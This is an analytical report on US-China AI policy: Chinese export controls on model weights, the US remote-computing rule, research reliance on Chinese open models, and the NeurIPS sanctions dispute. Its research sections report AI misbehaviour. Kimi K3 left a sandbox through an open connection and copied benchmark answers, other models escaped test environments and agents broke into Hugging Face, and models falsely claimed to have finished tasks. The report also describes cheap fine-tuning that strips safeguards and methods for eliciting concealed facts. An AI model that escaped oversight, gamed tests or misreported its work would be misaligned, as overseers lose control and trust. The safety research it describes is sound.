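The first threshold would not yet affect anyone. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceed the second threshold, two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no models that large yet, but their next ones could be. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Developers choose the number of parameters, so one could stay just below two trillion to avoid the rule.

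The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The draft doesn't specify a ranking, and a model could qualify through its overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. Rankings often differ, so a developer might not know whether it needs a licence until an official decides.

Training data can also bring a model under the rules. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category, and restrict those trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or economic stability. The Straits Times describes the two-trillion size threshold as applying to models trained on important data, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk both read it as applying to any model that large, whatever its training data.

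A licence requirement for weights sounds like the end of open release, but the draft is much milder than that. The treatment of a model that meets the conditions depends on how it reaches foreign users, as the ministry explained to Xinhua:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export licence |
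| From a new public release of weights | Automatic licence |
| From a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on other machines abroad | Licence required |

The ministry says an automatic licence would mean approval more or less on filing. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Colville also thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. That would matter to people who lack the hardware to run Chinese models themselves and use them through a host.

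So the draft would leave China's open releases largely intact, but give officials a procedure for stopping one later. Thorbecke reaches the same view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. A future ministry could make automatic licences harder to get without building a new system. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the China-led AI organisation. This is a first step towards making access depend on membership, although it gives members extra help without yet taking anything from anyone else.

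### What happened after the consultation

The public could comment on the revision until 15 November. Two days later, the state-run newspaper Global Times confirmed in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) that the consultation had ended, and called the revision routine. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law-firm note dated 20 November, describes the scope of the controls as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) is dated 3 December and still treats the controls as a proposal, but its text may be older.

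One part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. The requirement applies when they sell a technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add further cases. Registration isn't a licence, and the requirement ends when the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary system like this, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

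It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting new weights for anyone to download. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. The consultation may have led companies to publish sooner, because weights that were already public would fall outside the final rules.

### Whether Beijing was retaliating

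The ministry's spokesperson called the October revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Its stated purpose was to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The spokesperson argued that China was following normal practice because all major economies control exports in these fields.

In this case China seems to have borrowed an American threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order and the January 2025 US rule on model weights both used the figure of 10²⁶ operations before the Chinese ministry did. Copying a threshold is a weaker connection than retaliation, since a government can copy a rule because it is convenient or because a foreign precedent makes it easier to defend.

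Beijing sometimes says openly that it is retaliating. On 5 August it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, put seven American companies on a sanctions list and announced several other measures. The Japanese export-control centre CISTEC reports in *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) that the ministry presented them as countermeasures to US restrictions on Chinese equipment and imports. The ministry said it had no choice but to respond. It did not describe the AI catalogue in these terms.

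That silence is only moderate evidence, because the ministry can retaliate without saying so. It cited national security when it restricted exports of humanoid robots on 30 November, but *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called the step "tit-for-tat" because Washington had restricted foreign robots in July. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia also told the Associated Press that the AI catalogue could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements".

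Beijing's wish to preserve its leverage and keep Chinese technology in Chinese hands explains more of the draft. Seventeen of the 40 items have nothing to do with AI, including solar power, where Chinese companies lead the world. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The registration rules now directly cover a change to foreign control. In the Manus case Beijing was reacting to an American company's attempt to buy Chinese technology rather than to an American export ban.

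Most likely, American controls made it easier for Beijing to justify its own, and Chinese officials learned from them how such rules work, but Beijing would have wanted some control over its best AI technology anyway. The draft also appeared while the two governments were making progress in talks about AI safety, so it looks less like a step in an escalating conflict.

### The remote-computing rule

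Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips can rent them in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced American chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries in the same US export category, and to the overseas subsidiaries of all these companies.

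Total processing performance measures a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals a little over 750 H100s. That is plenty for running a model or fine-tuning a small one. But at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a typical figure, 750 H100s would need just over two years for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of China's largest so far. A developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several small sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

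The rule also applies to chips already installed. A foreign data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs authorisation. Centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, can qualify for an exemption.

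This licence requirement restricts access by nationality, which is one of the signs of a split, although it applies to computing power and not to models. Above the threshold, a Chinese company needs a licence even if its model is harmless, while a French company could rent the same machines without one. Commerce would reply that it can find out who owns a customer but can't inspect what the customer trains in a foreign data centre.

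The department also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, while Indonesia and Brazil helped found WAICO, so the five countries don't form a bloc. Commerce will consider how well each government cooperates on enforcement, which puts pressure on them to police Chinese customers, though it isn't asking them to give up Chinese models.

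The same rule abolished the unenforced US control category for the weights of advanced closed models, a month after Beijing proposed its own general control on weights. Washington can still restrict a particular company by letter, as it did in June, but the repeal is another step that doesn't fit a pattern of ever-tightening rules.

There is also little reason to think that the Chinese draft caused the American rule. The Commerce Department had sent a draft replacement for the 2025 framework to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March. In July the official in charge told Congress that new action was coming, according to the National Law Review's earlier article, though nobody outside government knew then whether it would cover remote computing. But the rule has an obvious origin in the US chip controls of 2022, which made rented chips more valuable to Chinese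 developers. The new rule extends those controls by closing off that alternative.

### What it could do to the next GLM and Kimi models

Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule. One source said the new rule could push the release back to the first three months of 2027, or even further. Moonshot now brings out a major model about every six months, but someone who knows its operations said the gap could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Both predictions appear in an article by the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026).

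These are guesses by unnamed people, and the one about Moonshot describes the worst case. Some data centres may get licences, and existing suppliers have until 17 February to obtain one. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay to GLM-5.5. Suppliers could have cut off Chinese customers early to be safe, but a model due that month would normally have finished most of its training before the rule began, so something else may have delayed it.

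American companies are also campaigning against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot has said Kimi K3's gains came from its design, not distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing would, because the measures interfere with the later stages of training that produce interim updates. He expects the computing limits to do more damage to the long initial training runs behind flagship models.

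The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips, so they may adapt faster. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the best American ones at first, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers harder to cut off.

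The American remote-computing rule could therefore affect users of open-weight models in other countries more in 2027 than China's draft. The draft would let Chinese developers keep publishing under an automatic licence, but the American rule could leave them with fewer new models to publish.

On 30 November the US government warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, citing recent Chinese laws. The next day China's Commerce Ministry replied that its laws were defensive and that American restrictions were the real risk, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026). It also complained directly about the remote-computing rule, accusing Washington of using it to suppress Chinese AI. This comes closer to a spiral than anything in October, because each government was now defending its position by pointing to the other's rules. But neither statement imposed a new control on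 models. The final catalogue will be better evidence of whether American restrictions cause Chinese ones. The case will be much stronger if the ministry drops automatic licences for open releases and names the November rule as its reason.

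## What safety researchers would lose without the other side's models

If the United States banned Chinese models, or China stopped publishing them, safety researchers who study or change a model's inner workings would lose much more than others. They need the weights, and the weights that researchers now use most come from China. Researchers who only send a model questions and read its answers can do that through a developer's paid service.

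### What weights allow that a paid interface does not

CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, looked at a sample of papers for its study *The Use of Open Models in Research* and found that researchers do almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. With open models, they also retrain the models on new data and examine how the models' internal parameters affect their behaviour.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Researchers with the weights can record the activations while the model answers and look, for example, for a pattern that accompanies false statements. They can also alter the activations partway through and see how the answer changes. A paid interface usually returns only text, which isn't enough for either experiment.

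Researchers can test a model's safeguards by retraining it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to Meta's open Llama 2 and to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they retrained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. So researchers can run some retraining experiments on closed models, but the company chooses which models to offer for fine-tuning and can reject the training data. It also keeps the retrained weights, so researchers can't inspect them to see what changed.

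Researchers also build flawed models on purpose. If they train a model to conceal a particular fact, for example, they know what a good detection method should find. A downloaded copy also stays the same, so a second laboratory can repeat an experiment years later. A company can update or retire a closed model at any time, after which outsiders can't repeat the work.

All of this requires enough hardware to run the model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one large data-centre chip. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. Most university groups cannot experiment on a model of that size, so the smaller Qwen models matter more to them than the Chinese flagship models.

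### A study that depended on Chinese censorship

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI need a model that gives false answers despite having the correct information. They usually train one to do so, but dishonesty created for an experiment may be easier to detect than dishonesty that occurs naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese models, which their developers had already trained to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 usually answers falsely but occasionally answers correctly, which suggests that it has the information.

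The team wrote its test in four steps:

1. An OpenAI model generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and Tibet.
2. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, answered each question five times. The team kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune its methods and 90 for the test itself.
3. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, answered each question 20 times. From these answers the team extracted more than 1,500 facts, keeping only those that appeared at least three times and that a Google model had confirmed.
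4. The team applied each technique to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and collected ten answers per question. The Google model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

Some techniques needed only a prompt. Few-shot prompting put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. Next-token completion dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply. The techniques that needed access to the model's weights included steering, which shifts the activations towards a pattern linked with truthfulness, and fine-tuning on examples of honesty about other subjects.

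| Technique | Access needed | Score, Qwen3-32B | Score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary prompt | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | Ordinary prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Next-token completion | Prompt without chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Steering | Weights | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | Ordinary prompt | 94.0 | 94.0 |

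The most effective method was an ordinary prompt for the larger model and fine-tuning for the smaller one. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller model got 26% of the facts right before fine-tuning and 73% after. The training examples contained none of these facts, so they must already have been stored in the model.

The team also tested ways to detect false answers. The simplest was to show the model its own answer, present it as another model's work and ask whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3%, the average of its accuracy on true answers and on false ones, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, took less compute but scored only 71.3%. It flagged 43% of the truthful answers as false, too many to rely on it alone. On the smaller model, the probe scored 82.7%, about as well as asking the model.

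The scores overstate how often Qwen gives false answers, because the team chose questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong. Some techniques may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with unrelated chat and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also helped. Political censorship may also differ from the deception that worries safety researchers most, in which a model hides a goal of its own.

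The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger Chinese models. Next-token completion raised DeepSeek R1's score from 15.3 to 82.6. Casademunt and colleagues didn't try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size.

American weights would have been a poor replacement here. The team considered a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but dropped it because it gave false answers much less often than R1. Natural dishonesty occurs in American models too. OpenAI's o3 falsely claimed to have completed tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results. Both models are closed, so outsiders could not have run the probes on them. The researchers worked through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and one of them works at Anthropic. Their methods could help audit both American and Chinese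 models.

### How often researchers use Chinese models

Researchers choose Qwen more often than any other open-weight family. Among 2026 papers that used models from only one family, 22.0% used Qwen, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Another 8.6% used Llama, 3.0% used DeepSeek, 1.9% used Google's Gemma, 0.8% used Mistral and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss. More than half of these papers used a closed family. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices.

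Papers that compare several model families relied on Chinese models even more. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of them, Llama in 41.3% and DeepSeek in 26.2%. The study warns that being one of ten models in a comparison is weaker evidence of dependence, because researchers could often drop one without changing their conclusion.

These figures cover language model research in general, and those for safety papers may be higher or lower. Researchers who study models' internals need weights, so they probably use open-weight models more than average, while those who test the most capable systems probably use them less.

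Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints (papers posted before peer review) for five model families, and counted each paper towards the country with the most authors on it. Researchers at companies showed a modest preference for models from their own country, but companies in both countries used models from both. The search missed papers that name their model only in the methods section, and it included papers that merely mention a model. The results are therefore better evidence of attention to Chinese models in both countries than of how much researchers' work depends on them.

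US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that company lawyers are wary of naming Chinese technology, and that patents therefore understate how much American businesses use it. Delay could explain some of the gap, since patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing and Chinese models became popular only recently. Either way, a legislator who used patents to estimate the cost of a ban would greatly underestimate it.

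### How governments test Chinese models

Open weights let a government test a foreign company's model without that company's help. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and has also reported security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models. It found that GLM-5.2 helped with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

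The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows what evaluators can do with less access. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. They apparently tested a hosted version, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how that version was set up. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability uses only the browser-flaw test, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

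The results were still useful. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

So a government can get a valuable early warning without weights, as long as the developer still serves foreign users. China's draft export catalogue would not restrict this kind of access, so these tests could continue even if officials blocked a release of weights, though not in a full split. Testing a closed model with its outer safeguards switched off also requires the developer's cooperation, which a Chinese company would have little reason to offer the US government.

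Private companies can test open models too, though their reports need checking. Frontier Security, an American company, tested Kimi K3 using software that UK AISI gives away. UK AISI had no part in the test, but in August 2026 news outlets reported that the model had escaped from a test environment belonging to the British government. A UK AISI representative quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) blamed Frontier's configuration of the software. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson still described the test environment as the UK institute's and left out its denial.

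While testing Kimi K3's defensive skills, Frontier accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's answers and copied the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It did not attack anyone, unlike the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models that had got out of test environments in the preceding weeks. Frontier's chief executive said Kimi K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". The joint government test is better evidence of weak safeguards, because copying an answer through an open connection takes little hacking skill. Frontier's more useful finding is that capable models, including American ones, may look for leaked answers, which can make any laboratory's test scores too high.

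### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after an attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran code through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) attributes the break-in to OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. Reconstructing what the agents did was therefore both AI safety work and computer security work.

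The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face first gave the log to leading closed models, which Brookings identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then used its own machines to run a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. The model helped staff work out the timeline, which credentials the agents had touched and which activity was a decoy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

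The case shows why an investigator needs a capable model that no outside company can block, but not that the model has to be Chinese, because Hugging Face doesn't report trying gpt-oss or Gemma. Hugging Face also makes its money from open models, so it had a reason to publicise the story, although it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could partly solve the problem by giving verified investigators less restricted models. But investigators would still have to send them the attack data, and would need to arrange access before an emergency.

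### What could replace them

American researchers who lost Chinese models would still have a reasonable choice of other models. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (November 2026) compared how well six open-weight models sort scientific papers. Three were Chinese, and the others were Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the French Mistral Medium 3.5. Without the Chinese models, the comparison would have been narrower but still possible. The researchers used all six through online services, so they didn't need their own copies of the weights.

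Western models are good enough for much methods research. A team developing a new way to read activations can start with Gemma as easily as with Qwen. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that, given the strength of gpt-oss, the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026, though far fewer people would use them. In cyber, however, UK AISI and CAISI rated China's GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model as of June, and Kimi K3, also Chinese, then beat it. Researchers who want to know what the strongest open-weight model can do in that field therefore have to test a Chinese one.

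Switching would also mean repeating experiments, because results from one model may not hold for another. In the censorship study, fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 23 points and the larger one's by only 9, even though both came from the same developer. A group with two years of results on Qwen would have to test which ones also hold on Gemma. This would be easier for a large laboratory than for a doctoral student with one borrowed chip.

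Chinese researchers would find it easier to do without American weights because they have strong open models at home, but they do use American ones. A *Wired* analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, while Qwen featured in more than 60 by American authors (reported in The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*, 2026). Llama has since lost its place as the standard open model, so Chinese reliance on it has probably fallen, and for most purposes a Chinese team could use Qwen instead.

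Researchers in both countries would lose the comparison between American and Chinese models, which neither side could replace. A flaw that appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma probably comes from the way everyone builds language models, while one that appears only in Qwen more likely comes from Alibaba's training. Researchers with models from only one country would find it harder to tell these apart, and might mistake a problem with that country's training practices for a problem with all language models.

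### What would disappear at once and what would fade

The immediate loss depends on which government acts. A US ban on using Chinese models could immediately stop American university projects, and American hosting companies would withdraw the models. A company in Hugging Face's position would need another model ready before the next attack. A ban on only new downloads would be much less disruptive because existing experiments could continue.

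If China stopped publishing weights, existing experiments could continue. Researchers would first lose the chance to look inside the newest models. They could not check whether retraining removes those models' safeguards, and outside companies could no longer run the newest models privately.

Researchers have already lost access to some Chinese weights without a split. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen without weights. Tencent and Moonshot have also reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training helps but isn't perfect. Outsiders would need the weights of such a model to test whether a little fine-tuning restores the missing abilities. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the company's account.

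Researchers can keep using models they have already downloaded, but how quickly those copies become outdated depends on the research. For tests of dangerous abilities, it happens within months or even weeks. Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24% on the benchmark for developing cyberattacks. A laboratory that still had only GLM-5.2 would already be underestimating the abilities of the models attackers can download.

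Research on methods goes out of date more slowly. Qwen3-32B was still a good subject for the censorship study, which appeared almost a year after Alibaba released the model. Users can also improve old copies by fine-tuning them. Jin and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on public tests, most clearly among small models. The comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned versions, because it matches the best of 1,792 derived models against 189 official ones. Researchers also can't use fine-tuning to study a behaviour that appears only in larger or more recent systems, such as the coordinated break-in at Hugging Face.

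The small Qwen models that fit on one chip are far below the size limit in China's draft catalogue. Alibaba could still need an automatic licence to publish a new one if it had enough users to count as a global top-ten model.

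## What would happen to joint papers, conferences and scientific dialogues

People can download a model without speaking to its developers, so American and Chinese researchers could lose contact with each other even while models still moved freely between the two countries. Scientists from the two countries already write a smaller share of AI papers together than they used to, although neither government has banned joint research outright.

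### How much joint work there is

China is the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers, measured by shared authorship of papers (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). It overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 and led every year through 2022, though the figures for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. But a large majority of American safety research had no foreign author.

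The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI research in general peaked in 2019. She sees research networks forming two clusters, one around each country. Both findings can be true, since China can remain America's largest partner while the partnership shrinks. Neither finding shows what has happened to joint safety papers since 2022.

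A falling share of joint papers can also mislead. If researchers in two countries keep writing 1,000 papers a year together while the total doubles from 20,000 to 40,000, the joint share halves even though they collaborate as much as before. Chinese output has grown fast enough for this to matter. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body in New York, published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40% had a corresponding author in China, double the figure for 2020.

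Co-authorship counts also miss a lot of collaboration. When a Chinese doctoral student and an American supervisor at the same US university write a paper, it counts as purely American. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reports an Economist estimate that about half the papers at one leading conference in 2025 involved someone with a Chinese academic background. A rule against cross-border projects would not affect this kind of work, but a rule against Chinese students would end much of it. The counts also leave out reviewing, conversations at conferences and researchers' use of each other's models, and they lag behind events because a paper published this year may come from a project that began two years ago.

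### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

A dispute in March 2026 showed how quickly one of the main meeting places for US and Chinese researchers could fail. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, drew roughly 25,000 people and 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to KrASIA. China's Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation on accepted papers, ahead of Google. A non-profit foundation in California runs the conference, so US sanctions law applies wherever it is held.

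The foundation's 2026 handbook, published on 23 March, said US law prevented NeurIPS from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution. It linked to a US Treasury search tool whose results included Chinese companies such as Huawei. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

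On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* reports that the CCF also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. Chinese universities use the CCF's ratings in promotions and performance reviews, so dropping NeurIPS could hurt the careers of researchers who publish there.

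On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation went further, saying it would delete NeurIPS from its own list. Caixin reports that two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles, and that an associate professor at the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. These names come from an AI-generated summary that makes a mistake about the sanctions, so they may be unreliable. Some Chinese scientists also turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing. The boycott extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review although she had no link to a listed institution, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

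On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. CAST also said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer count papers accepted there as representative work when scientists applied for its projects. NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blaming miscommunication with its legal team and saying it had never intended to go beyond what the law required.

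The Chinese boycott probably sped up the reversal but was not the only reason for it. The timing suggests that the boycott contributed, and the threat was serious because NeurIPS relied on more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025 and cannot easily replace a large group of them in one season. But researchers outside China were also objecting, and the foundation had a legal error to correct in any case.

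### The legal mistake

The Treasury's search tool covers several lists with very different consequences. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose US assets the government has frozen and with whom Americans may not do business. Another names companies that Washington links to China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not trade those companies' publicly listed securities, but the list does not forbid anyone to review their papers. NeurIPS's ban covered these companies anyway, because it applied to "sanctioned institutions" and linked to the whole tool. Some Chinese-language coverage blamed the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is separate from both.

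The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and people or institutions that represent or are affiliated with them. It still makes a small error, placing the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* added to the confusion by quoting the narrower SDN wording as the original clause.

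Even the corrected policy excludes Chinese organisations on the SDN list. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, puts their number at about 873, though few are likely to submit machine learning papers.

It is also unclear whether the law requires restrictions this broad. No court has directly ruled on whether peer review is a "service" that sanctions forbid, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The US government has relaxed similar restrictions twice. In 2004 the Treasury dropped a demand that journals get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers until the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review. The Treasury has issued no such clarification for NeurIPS, so the policy rests on the foundation's own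 reading of the law. A more cautious legal team could widen it again. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

### What China kept in place

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology, but it explained them in a way that made them milder. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* sets out the details:

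- Scientists may still attend with their own money or with funding from elsewhere.
- CAST will not interfere with submissions, and says it does not attach any political or moral meaning to them.
- Authors of 2026 papers can ask the relevant national society to assess their work, and CAST will then give credit according to the result.
- CAST will decide later how to treat papers from 2027 onwards.

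A Chinese scientist with a NeurIPS paper faces extra paperwork and a smaller travel budget, but not a ban. Many seem to have feared worse. A scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior reviewing role, told The Wire China in April that many of his peers would not submit in case others judged submitting "politically incorrect" and their careers suffered. CAST had said the opposite, but young researchers may not want to rely on that when deciding where to send a year's work.

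There seems to have been no announcement since then that CAST has lifted the measures. Attendance is not yet known, because the main conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. A complete Chinese boycott looks unlikely, because the organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) also announces Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. But a few prominent names don't show how many less senior researchers are staying away. The number of accepted papers with authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 2025, would be better evidence.

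The CCF downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its A category to B, but Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. This suggests that official disapproval may have less effect than the boycott calls implied, although a downgrade is much milder than a call to boycott and doesn't imply that submitting a paper is disloyal.

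China had 669 registrations for the IJCAI meeting in Bremen, slightly more than Germany, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. An Bo, one of the programme's organisers, said that strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. Researchers lost contact because of a third country's decisions, not American sanctions or Chinese boycotts. Holding a conference outside the United States helps people who cannot get American visas only if the host country lets them in.

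### Whether conferences would separate

A lasting boycott would hurt Western conferences because so much of their work now comes from China. At ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the 50 most productive institutions in 2026, according to an analysis reported by the South China Morning Post. China also overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, according to AI World, a tool that maps AI research, cited by The Wire China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at NeurIPS at only 12% to 15%, which is hard to reconcile with AI World's result unless the two used very different methods. Even if the lower estimate is right, a boycott would leave a large gap in the programme.

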